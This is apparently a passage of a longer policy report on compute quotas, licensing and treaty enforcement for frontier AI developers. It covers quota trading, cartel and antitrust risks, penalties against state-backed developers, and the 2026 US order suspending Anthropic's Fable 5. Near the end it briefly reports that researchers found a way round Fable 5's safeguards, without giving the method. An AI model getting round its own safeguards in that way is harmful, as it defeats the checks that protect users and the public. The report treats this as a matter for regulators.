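A looser limit costs much less, because the early sales bring most of the gain. With a limit of 8 units, the companies make three sales and gain $15 billion, and Cedar keeps 2 units, a quarter of what Alder has. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035 if governments adopt the plan. Whether a quarter is enough depends on the size of the training runs. If Alder's best model takes 3 units to train, Cedar cannot train its equal with 2, so the treaty has not preserved a second frontier developer.

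The $16 billion also covers only the two companies, so it leaves out Sorland's fear of depending on Norland's AI. Sorland would probably forbid Cedar to sell even one unit to Alder, whatever the price.

### Market power

The gain of $16 billion requires both companies to accept the price of a unit rather than try to influence it. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), the economist Robert Hahn showed that when one large firm can move the price of permits and the others cannot, trade leads to the efficient result only if the large firm starts with exactly the number of permits it would hold after perfectly competitive trade. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price down, and if it starts with more, it sells too few in order to keep the price up.

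In the example, Alder is the large firm and has to pay the same price for every unit it buys. To buy four units, it must offer $11 billion each, because Cedar won't sell the fourth for less. The four units are worth $54 billion to Alder and cost it $44 billion, a profit of $10 billion. If it buys only three, it can offer $10 billion each. Those units are worth $42 billion to Alder and cost it $30 billion, a profit of $12 billion. So Alder buys three, and the companies' joint gain is $15 billion instead of the $16 billion they would gain from trading four.

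Giving Alder 9 units at the start would have avoided the loss, but a regulator that knew 9 was the efficient figure would not need a market to find it. In carbon markets with thousands of firms, regulators can usually allocate permits on grounds of fairness and rely on trade to make the allocation efficient. With few buyers, the initial allocation also affects how well the market works.

Hahn's model fits AI only roughly, because all six licence holders would have some power over the price. Alder and Cedar might also agree privately on the fourth sale, since both could profit from it. But to agree, each would have to reveal roughly what compute was worth to it, and therefore something about its plans.

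A bigger danger is that a company buys compute to keep it from a rival. Misiolek and Elder examined this motive in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (1989). If each unit Cedar gives up is worth an extra $2 billion to Alder because Cedar's customers switch, the fifth unit is worth $13 billion to Alder and $12 billion to Cedar. If the two bargain over one unit at a time, Alder buys all five and Cedar stops training. Part of Alder's gain then comes from having no competitor. A holding limit prevents this, and so would a rule that cancels units a company buys but does not use.

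### How better methods loosen a quota

Like a fixed threshold, a fixed quota goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, the quota that holds ability level after t years is:

quota after t years = starting quota / gᵗ

If g is 3, the 10 units must shrink to 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two, a ninth of the original.

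Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the reduction at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the main estimates and gives a best guess of about 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which relies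 partly on experiments, estimates a factor of about 2.1 a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | 10 units must shrink in two years to |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 2.3 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.5 to 0.3 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 0.1 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 0.003 |

Epoch AI's figure is the best starting point because it takes the other estimates into account and includes the later stages of training. However, a treaty should not fix it as a constant, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and capability tests go out of date before they can be used to track a long trend.

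The rate may also be rising. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this figure doesn't measure efficiency alone. But Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks getting more out of the same compute accounts for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

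The price of using a finished model falls even faster, by about 40 times a year on Astral Codex Ten's figure, but a treaty should not use that number to set training quotas. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes the effect of hardware prices, but its estimate still covers the efficiency of running models rather than training them. If negotiators cut training quotas 40-fold each year, the quotas would be 1/1,600 of their original size after two years.

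Even a quota that never shrank would slow progress. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the combined increase is 15-fold, and a fixed quota would reduce it to threefold. Measured in doublings, progress would be about 60 percent slower, or about 40 percent slower if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

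The slowdown could be greater, because some improvements in method make a big difference only in large runs. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a new design that might save 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of past gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes of this kind. If that is right, a quota that stops runs from growing would also prevent much of the gain in efficiency, so the quota would not have to shrink nearly as fast.

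That would favor a quota, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. Davidson doubts that the effect is large in AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably measure their progress every few months.

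However fast efficiency grows, the treaty has to allow for frequent changes to quotas. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for states to review a compute threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and a view that such limits need revising "every couple of months". If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a quota that was right in January would be nearly ten times too high by the end of December. The treaty could instead cut quotas automatically each month, by about 9 percent if efficiency grows threefold a year, unless the members voted to change the pace.

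### Warships and refrigerants

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to hold their tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American figure and settled for 60. The three navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, which shows that rival powers can accept unequal quotas on something large and easy to count.

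But the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting the number of cruisers, and the navies started building them up to that size. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927, and they and Japan did not limit them until 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

Kaplan warned that if a cap covered only pretraining, AI companies could shift their efforts in the same way, for example into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that companies could also use the time to find better ways to train. A quota should therefore count every stage of training and the experiments that lead up to it, though it could not count ideas for better training methods.

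The Washington treaty also forbade its members to sell or give warships to other navies. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, by contrast, let a state transfer part of its production allowance to another for a set period, as long as their combined production stayed within their combined limit and both told the treaty's secretariat. Negotiators created a common unit by weighting each chemical by the damage it does, so a tonne of one fire-extinguishing gas counts as ten tonnes of a common refrigerant. As the limits tightened, transfers let companies close underused factories and concentrate production in the rest. Developed countries ended nearly all production of the main refrigerants by 1996.

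The refrigerant treaty shows that states can transfer quotas under a shrinking total without undermining the agreement. But no government minded much if another country made the last of the refrigerants, because they brought no military advantage and were being phased out. Norland and Sorland would care a great deal who did the last of the frontier training, so they are more likely to fix a total for each state and allow trade only within it. Alder could then buy from Birch, up to a holding limit, but Cedar would have nobody in its own state to trade with.

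## Whether licensing turns developers into a cartel

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit output, fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. If Norland and Sorland capped the amount of frontier AI that Alder, Birch and Cedar could supply, the cap would give the three companies the benefits of a cartel. Critics of licensing make three distinct charges: licences keep newcomers out, joint limits raise prices, and the licensed firms end up writing the rules.

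### What a joint limit does to prices

Suppose the price customers will pay for AI services is 100 minus the number of units on sale, and each unit costs 20 to supply. If the three companies decide separately how much to sell, each does best by selling 20 units when the other two do the same. Together they sell 60 units at a price of 40, and each company makes a profit of 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

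The two governments then cap sales at 45 units for safety reasons, 15 for each company. The price rises to 55, and each company makes a profit of 15 × 35 = 525.

| | Units sold | Price | Profit per company | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent companies | 60 | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Three companies under a joint cap | 45 | 55 | 525 | 1,575 |
| A single monopolist | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

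The cap gives the companies 98 percent of what a monopoly would earn, even if nobody intended that. Customers lose about 788 from the higher price and the purchases they no longer make. The companies gain 375 of that, and the other 413 is a net loss, so the cap is worth having only if it prevents more than 413 of harm.

The governments can therefore infer very little from Alder's support for the cap about whether Alder thinks AI is dangerous. In this example, any cap between 20 and 60 units raises the companies' total profit, and only a cap below 20 would reduce it. Safety rules that raise costs reduce profit instead. If compulsory testing added 8 to the cost of every unit, each company would sell 18 units at a price of 46, and its profit would fall by 76 to 324. So a company that asks for expensive tests on its own products deserves more trust than one that asks for a limit on everybody's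 output.

Private cartels often fail because members cheat. If Birch secretly exceeded the cap and sold 25 units, the price would fall to 45 and Birch would make a profit of 625, while Alder's and Cedar's profits would fall to 375 each. A licensing authority can use inspectors and electricity meters to catch Birch, so its cap would probably last much longer than a private agreement.

The example fits a cap on the compute that companies use to serve customers better than it fits a limit on pace. During a 75-day wait between models, Alder could keep selling as much of its current model as it liked. Companies with equally good models might even cut prices further, since none would have a better product to offer. They would still save money by not having to rush their research.

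The market is competitive now, so customers could lose out if licensing turned developers into a cartel. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition agency, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw bigger risks to competition in the supply of chips, power and construction.

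### How a safety rule can keep newcomers out

Suppose the cap is removed and each company also spends 200 a year on training, however much it sells. If a fourth company enters, each of the four sells 16 units at a price of 36 and makes 256, or 56 after paying for training, so entry is worthwhile.

If a licence added 60 a year to every company's costs for tests and paperwork, the fourth company would lose 4 a year, so it would stay out. Established companies can therefore gain from a licence even though they also pay for it. Each of the other three would keep 140 a year after paying the 60, compared with the 56 it would have made with no licence and four companies in the market.

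At the frontier, the cost of a licence is unlikely to keep newcomers out, because chips and electricity already cost billions. Delay could be a bigger barrier. A newcomer that waits a year for its first licence may find its model out of date, while Alder, whose staff already know the inspectors, gets its licence in two months.

### Who writes the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. A few firms each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists and campaigns, while most of the millions of customers who each lose a little never notice. Stigler expected that any industry with enough political power would use the state to control who can enter its market.

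American airlines fitted the theory well. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed routes and approved fares, had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much for similar distances. Licensed occupations provide similar evidence. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found that American workers with a licence earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers without one, though some of the difference may reflect skill.

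But in 1978 Congress abolished the board's control over routes and fares, against the wishes of most large airlines, which is hard to explain if industries get the rules they want. Nuclear licensing did not enrich American utilities either. They cancelled more than a hundred reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because tighter safety rules had made reactors more expensive. Sam Peltzman, another economist, revised Stigler's theory in 1976. In his version, politicians weigh an industry's support against its customers' anger, so capture is most likely when the public isn't paying attention. Frontier AI has the few firms with huge stakes that Stigler's theory requires, but since the incidents of 2026 the public has also paid it a great deal of attention.

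David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for American legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI. He also suggested that fears about AI were overblown and "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

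Some people who take the dangers seriously do not trust Amodei to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design.

Amodei's defenders can answer Sacks with Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and so pushes others to copy it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

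His plan would not protect a lead very well. If everyone had to wait 75 days, Alder would stay as many months ahead of Birch as before, but slower progress would make those months a smaller advantage. But the outside tests and embedded evaluators would burden newcomers, especially small ones, more than established developers.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives critics better evidence. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would override some state AI laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety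 first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors, and Hashim accused it of seeking rules that would be too easy on itself. A company that drafts the law could write rules that do both. Governments need the companies' technical knowledge to write good rules, but they can take evidence from Alder without letting it set the threshold for stopping its own models.

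### When competition law forbids a safety agreement

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He conceded in September that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal without hearing any justification. An agreement by rivals to stop developing and releasing products could fall into that category, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

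A court that did weigh benefits against harm might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss.

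Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The firm promises and checks that would make a pause reliable are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

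European law raises the same problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI companies that meet to discuss safety could similarly agree on how little of it to provide. But Article 101 allows an exemption when an agreement brings progress that benefits customers and restricts competition no more than necessary. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let manufacturers agree to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines.

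Developers can be sued for coordinating with each other. In September 2026 a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Senators had been working on an antitrust exemption before then. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had at one stage secured a narrow one in the annual defence legislation. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an amendment that would let companies exchange information about serious AI security risks and coordinate delays in training or release (Congressional Record, 2026). Companies would have to notify the Attorney General before coordinating a delay, but would not need approval. A company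 that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security.

The amendment explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging price data from what the clause on sharing risk information permits. Worryingly, it has no such exclusion for the clause on coordinated delays, where companies would be most tempted to form a cartel. The notices would also stay secret, so customers could not easily learn which product the companies had agreed to hold back. The Attorney General could, however, ask a court to stop an agreement made in bad faith.

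The Trump administration called the AI companies' bid for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

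Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department gives its view of a plan in advance. One expert warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

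Licensing by statute would avoid most of the problem. Felstead notes that companies obeying a binding order to stop are plainly not conspiring. Alder and Birch would need no exemption if Norland's law told each of them what to do, but they would need one, or at least guidance, if the law merely encouraged them to meet and agree on limits.

Under an international regime, one country's order may not protect a company in another country's courts. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices. The manufacturers replied that Chinese law had required it, and China's government supported them. A jury awarded the buyers damages in 2013, and an appeals court dismissed the case only in 2021, out of respect for Chinese law. To spare Cedar a similar fight, every member state would have to write the treaty's limits into its own law.

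### How governments let airlines fix fares

Governments have approved an international cartel before. In the Bermuda Agreement of 1946, Britain and the United States let airlines set fares together through their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), subject to approval by both governments. Other countries followed. Airlines met in regional conferences and had to agree on fares unanimously, so the least efficient airline could hold out for high fares.

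Airlines then competed on comfort, and IATA began to regulate that too. The cheapest transatlantic tickets were supposed to come with simple food, but some carriers were serving lavish open sandwiches, so in 1958 IATA ruled on what counted as a sandwich. An Icelandic airline outside IATA attracted passengers with cheaper flights through Reykjavik.

Government approval was a weak check because many of the governments owned the airlines. Sorland would be in the same position if it owned Cedar and voted on a joint cap. The arrangement was also hard to end. The United States and the EU kept their legal protection for fare conferences on transatlantic routes until 2007, sixty-one years after Bermuda.

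Airline safety did not depend on government control of fares and routes. When Congress deregulated domestic fares and routes in 1978, it kept the licensing of aircraft, pilots and airlines. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, and flying continued to get safer. An AI authority could likewise decide whether Alder's model is safe without deciding how much of it Alder may sell. That is a good reason to prefer tests and waiting periods to a joint cap, unless the danger comes from the total amount of AI in use.

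### Remedies and what they cost in safety

Open entry addresses the objection that licences exclude newcomers, but it does little to lower prices if total output stays capped. With four companies sharing 45 units, customers still pay 55 per unit. Each company earns a profit of 394, less than the 400 it earned before the cap, so it has less reason to want the cap. Adding another developer also increases the safety risk.

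Fees scaled to size also help newcomers, since a company with a tenth of Alder's sales would pay a tenth as much. The American drug regulator charges more than $4 million to review a new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Inspecting a small developer may cost almost as much as inspecting a large one, though, so the authority must cover the shortfall or it will inspect small developers less carefully. Fees can also remove the extra profit companies make from a joint cap. In the example, a charge of 8.33 on each of the 45 units would raise 375 and return each company's profit to 400, its level without the cap. Customers would still pay 55, but the money could pay for inspectors.

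Lighter rules below the frontier would let small companies grow before they faced the full cost of a licence. This remedy weakens safety the most, because a small model distilled from a large one may still be dangerous. The rules should therefore be lighter only on paperwork and fees, and the authority should remain free to test any model it suspects is dangerous.

Of the protections against higher prices, a ban on sharing price data would interfere least with safety inspections, because inspectors do not need to know what Alder charges to judge whether its model might escape. They do need to know how much compute Alder uses, and that figure would help its competitor Birch estimate how much Alder can sell. The authority could collect the compute figures itself and publish only delayed totals. Engineers at different developers could still warn one another immediately about a dangerous fault.

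The rules could also require licence holders to sell rivals access to their models on fair terms, so that companies without a licence could build products on them. Researchers would need deeper access to check safety claims, and their checks would make it harder for licence holders to control the evidence behind the rules. Both kinds of access would make the models easier to steal or imitate. To reduce this risk, the authority could have researchers work on supervised computers and let rivals buy the models' answers but not their weights, with limits on bulk purchases.

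Licences that expire, say after five years, answer the objections about newcomers and rule-writing, because no company could treat its position as permanent and the authority would have to review the rules. But a company that expects to lose its licence has little reason to spend money on safety in the final year, and somebody must guard its models afterwards. Renewal should be likely for a company with a good safety record, and any company that leaves should have to pay in advance for securing or deleting its weights. A shorter term would further weaken the companies' hold on the market, but those risky final years would come more often.

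## Revoking the licence of a developer backed by a state

Suppose inspectors find that Cedar has trained a model twice as large as its licence allows and falsified the records. The licensing authority votes to revoke the licence. Cedar's data centres, engineers and bank accounts are all in Sorland, its sponsoring state, and Sorland's government announces that Cedar will keep operating and that Sorland will leave the treaty if anyone interferes. The authority can remove Cedar from its register, but it cannot shut down Cedar's computers without help from Sorland or from someone with leverage over Sorland.

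### From fines to penalties on the sponsor

The authority would normally try something milder first.

| Penalty | What it costs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money | Cedar or Sorland has to pay |
| Added conditions | Some of Cedar's freedom, such as a ban on connecting one model to the internet | Cedar has to obey and let inspectors check |
| Suspension | Cedar's right to train or run a model until it repairs a fault | Sorland has to enforce it if Cedar refuses |
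| Revocation | The same right, permanently | Sorland has to enforce it if Cedar refuses |
| Penalty on the sponsoring state | Sorland's access to chips, markets or votes | The other states can act alone |

A fine means little to a company whose government can refund it. The authority could get round this by making every licence holder deposit, say, $5 billion in a neutral country when it receives its licence, and taking any fine from the deposit. If engineers can repair a fault, the authority can attach conditions to the licence. A suspension gives the authority time to investigate, and Sorland can accept it more easily than revocation because Cedar will get its licence back. Revocation removes that incentive to cooperate, so the authority should reserve it for developers that deceive inspectors or keep repeating a serious breach.

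Penalties on Sorland also hurt people who had nothing to do with Cedar, such as patients at a hospital that can no longer buy chips. But they are the only penalties in the table that never require Sorland's help, which is why Trager and colleagues' import bans and Belfield's chip treaty rely on them.

### When a threat to revoke is credible

A threat is credible if those who made it would still want to carry it out after it fails to deter. Norland might threaten to end all trade with Sorland if Cedar cheats. If Cedar cheats anyway, ending trade will not undo the breach and may hurt Norland more than the breach did. Sorland's ministers can foresee this, so they will probably ignore the threat.

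A simple game shows what the other states have to weigh after a breach. If they revoke Cedar's licence and Sorland gives way, they gain 10. If Sorland leaves the regime instead, they lose 30. Tolerating the breach costs them 5. Let p be the chance that Sorland gives way:

value of revoking = 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

Revocation is worthwhile if 40p − 30 is greater than −5, so p, the probability that Sorland gives way, must exceed 0.625. If the others think Sorland is as likely to leave as to give way, p is only 0.5 and they will tolerate the breach.

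Now suppose the others control the supply of advanced chips, or markets that Cedar needs. Sorland can still leave, but it can do less harm outside, so its departure costs the others only 10:

value of revoking = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is greater than −5 if p exceeds 0.25, so the threat is now credible even if Sorland will probably leave. It became credible because the others made Sorland's departure less harmful to themselves, which stronger wording would not have achieved. Control of chips should also raise p, since it gives Sorland more to lose by leaving.

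That leverage can weaken over time. A government that expects to lose its chip supply has good reason to build its own factories, as China has done under American export controls. If Sorland succeeds in doing so, the loss from its departure rises back towards 30.

Alder and Birch might cheat too if they saw Cedar get away with it. The harm from tolerating the breach might then rise from 5 to 15, and revocation would be worthwhile at any p above 0.375.

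A milder penalty may be better than revocation, even when revocation is better than doing nothing. Suppose Sorland would accept revocation with a probability of 0.7 and a 90-day suspension with a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that a successful revocation is worth 10 to the others and a successful suspension only 6. With the original loss of 30 if Sorland refuses, revocation is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and suspension is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 2.4.

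The others have to guess p, and Sorland will want them to guess low. It could pass a law against closing Cedar, or start to leave the treaty and see what the others offer.

### How four governments responded to penalties

North Korea did something like this in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and North Korea gave notice that March, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

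The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea has since tested five more bombs. Other countries had tolerated the breach when it was easiest to act, partly because China, North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, opposed sanctions.

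Iran stayed in the treaty. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for those sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

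The deal's negotiators foresaw that Russia or China might use a veto to protect Iran, so they included a procedure called snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto continued relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

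Iran did not give way. It had already suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, and has since allowed occasional visits to undamaged sites but none to the bombed ones. *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (Arab News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States, Britain, France and five other countries were still calling on all UN members to apply the restored sanctions fully. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again, with Russia and China opposed. Russia and China had again rejected the legitimacy of the committee overseeing the sanctions, effectively blocking its work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). Later that month Iran's president said his country would accept verification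 only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

An AI treaty could copy snapback by making Cedar's licence lapse 30 days after inspectors reported a serious breach, unless the member states voted to keep it. Sorland could not save the licence with a veto. The treaty would have to specify who can start the 30-day countdown. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after it had left the Iran deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. Iran's case also shows that a penalty can be legally in force while powerful states refuse to apply it. If Sorland's allies kept selling it chips, the lapse of Cedar's licence would change little.

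In April 2021, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights, including its right to vote, the Oman Observer reported. No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday. Syria had joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia, Syria's ally, joined the demand for disarmament. It gave up the chemicals it declared, but inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest, and Syria completed none of the required measures. Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked any measure stronger than suspension in the Security Council.

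The suspension did little harm to Syria's government and had little effect. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that the required measures were still incomplete in April 2026. Syria began to cooperate more after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors visit more than 20 sites and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. Inspectors have information about over 100 suspect locations besides the 26 that Syria had declared, and the search has already turned up dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets.

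Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after it had completed every required measure, which would have kept penalising a government that was cooperating. Members therefore let the executive council decide whether to restore the rights based on "any progress made" (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. From the start, an AI treaty should let the authority restore permissions in stages.

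Mexico's case went much better. On 25 May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international safety standards and lowered the country's rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). The FAA sent experts several times to help the Mexican regulator fix the problems. It restored the rating on 14 September 2023, which allowed Mexican airlines to add new routes again, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

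The FAA could impose its penalty without anyone else's approval. The penalty denied Mexican airlines business they wanted but let them keep their existing flights, which they could still lose. Mexico's regulator had specific faults to fix, expert help in fixing them and a clear reward for doing so. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 also accepted limits on their nuclear programmes when they were offered something in return. Syria gave up its declared chemicals when its main ally, Russia, supported the demand, and Iran agreed to its deal after Russia and China had voted for sanctions.

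Four cases cannot show which of these features mattered most. Mexico's government also had no reason to want unsafe airlines, whereas the other three governments were protecting weapons they thought they needed. North Korea is therefore a better comparison than Mexico if Sorland sees Cedar as part of its defence. If Sorland values Cedar mainly for exports, Mexico is a fair comparison, and the authority could let Cedar keep selling its approved models while fixing its faults.

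### The American order of June 2026

The United States has shown how quickly a government can stop a domestic developer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls three days later to bar the company from providing either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night.

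Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that a new filter blocked the researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 for all users the next day. Access to Mythos 5 was at first restored only to a set of American organisations.

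Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the flaw as minor. But even if the government was right about the danger, its order was in effect a suspension that ended with added conditions. A regulator with a proper procedure might have started with those conditions. Export law was also poorly suited to the case because, according to a legal analysis Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order within two weeks. Rasser wants a law creating a security review agency with emergency powers and proportionate remedies. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

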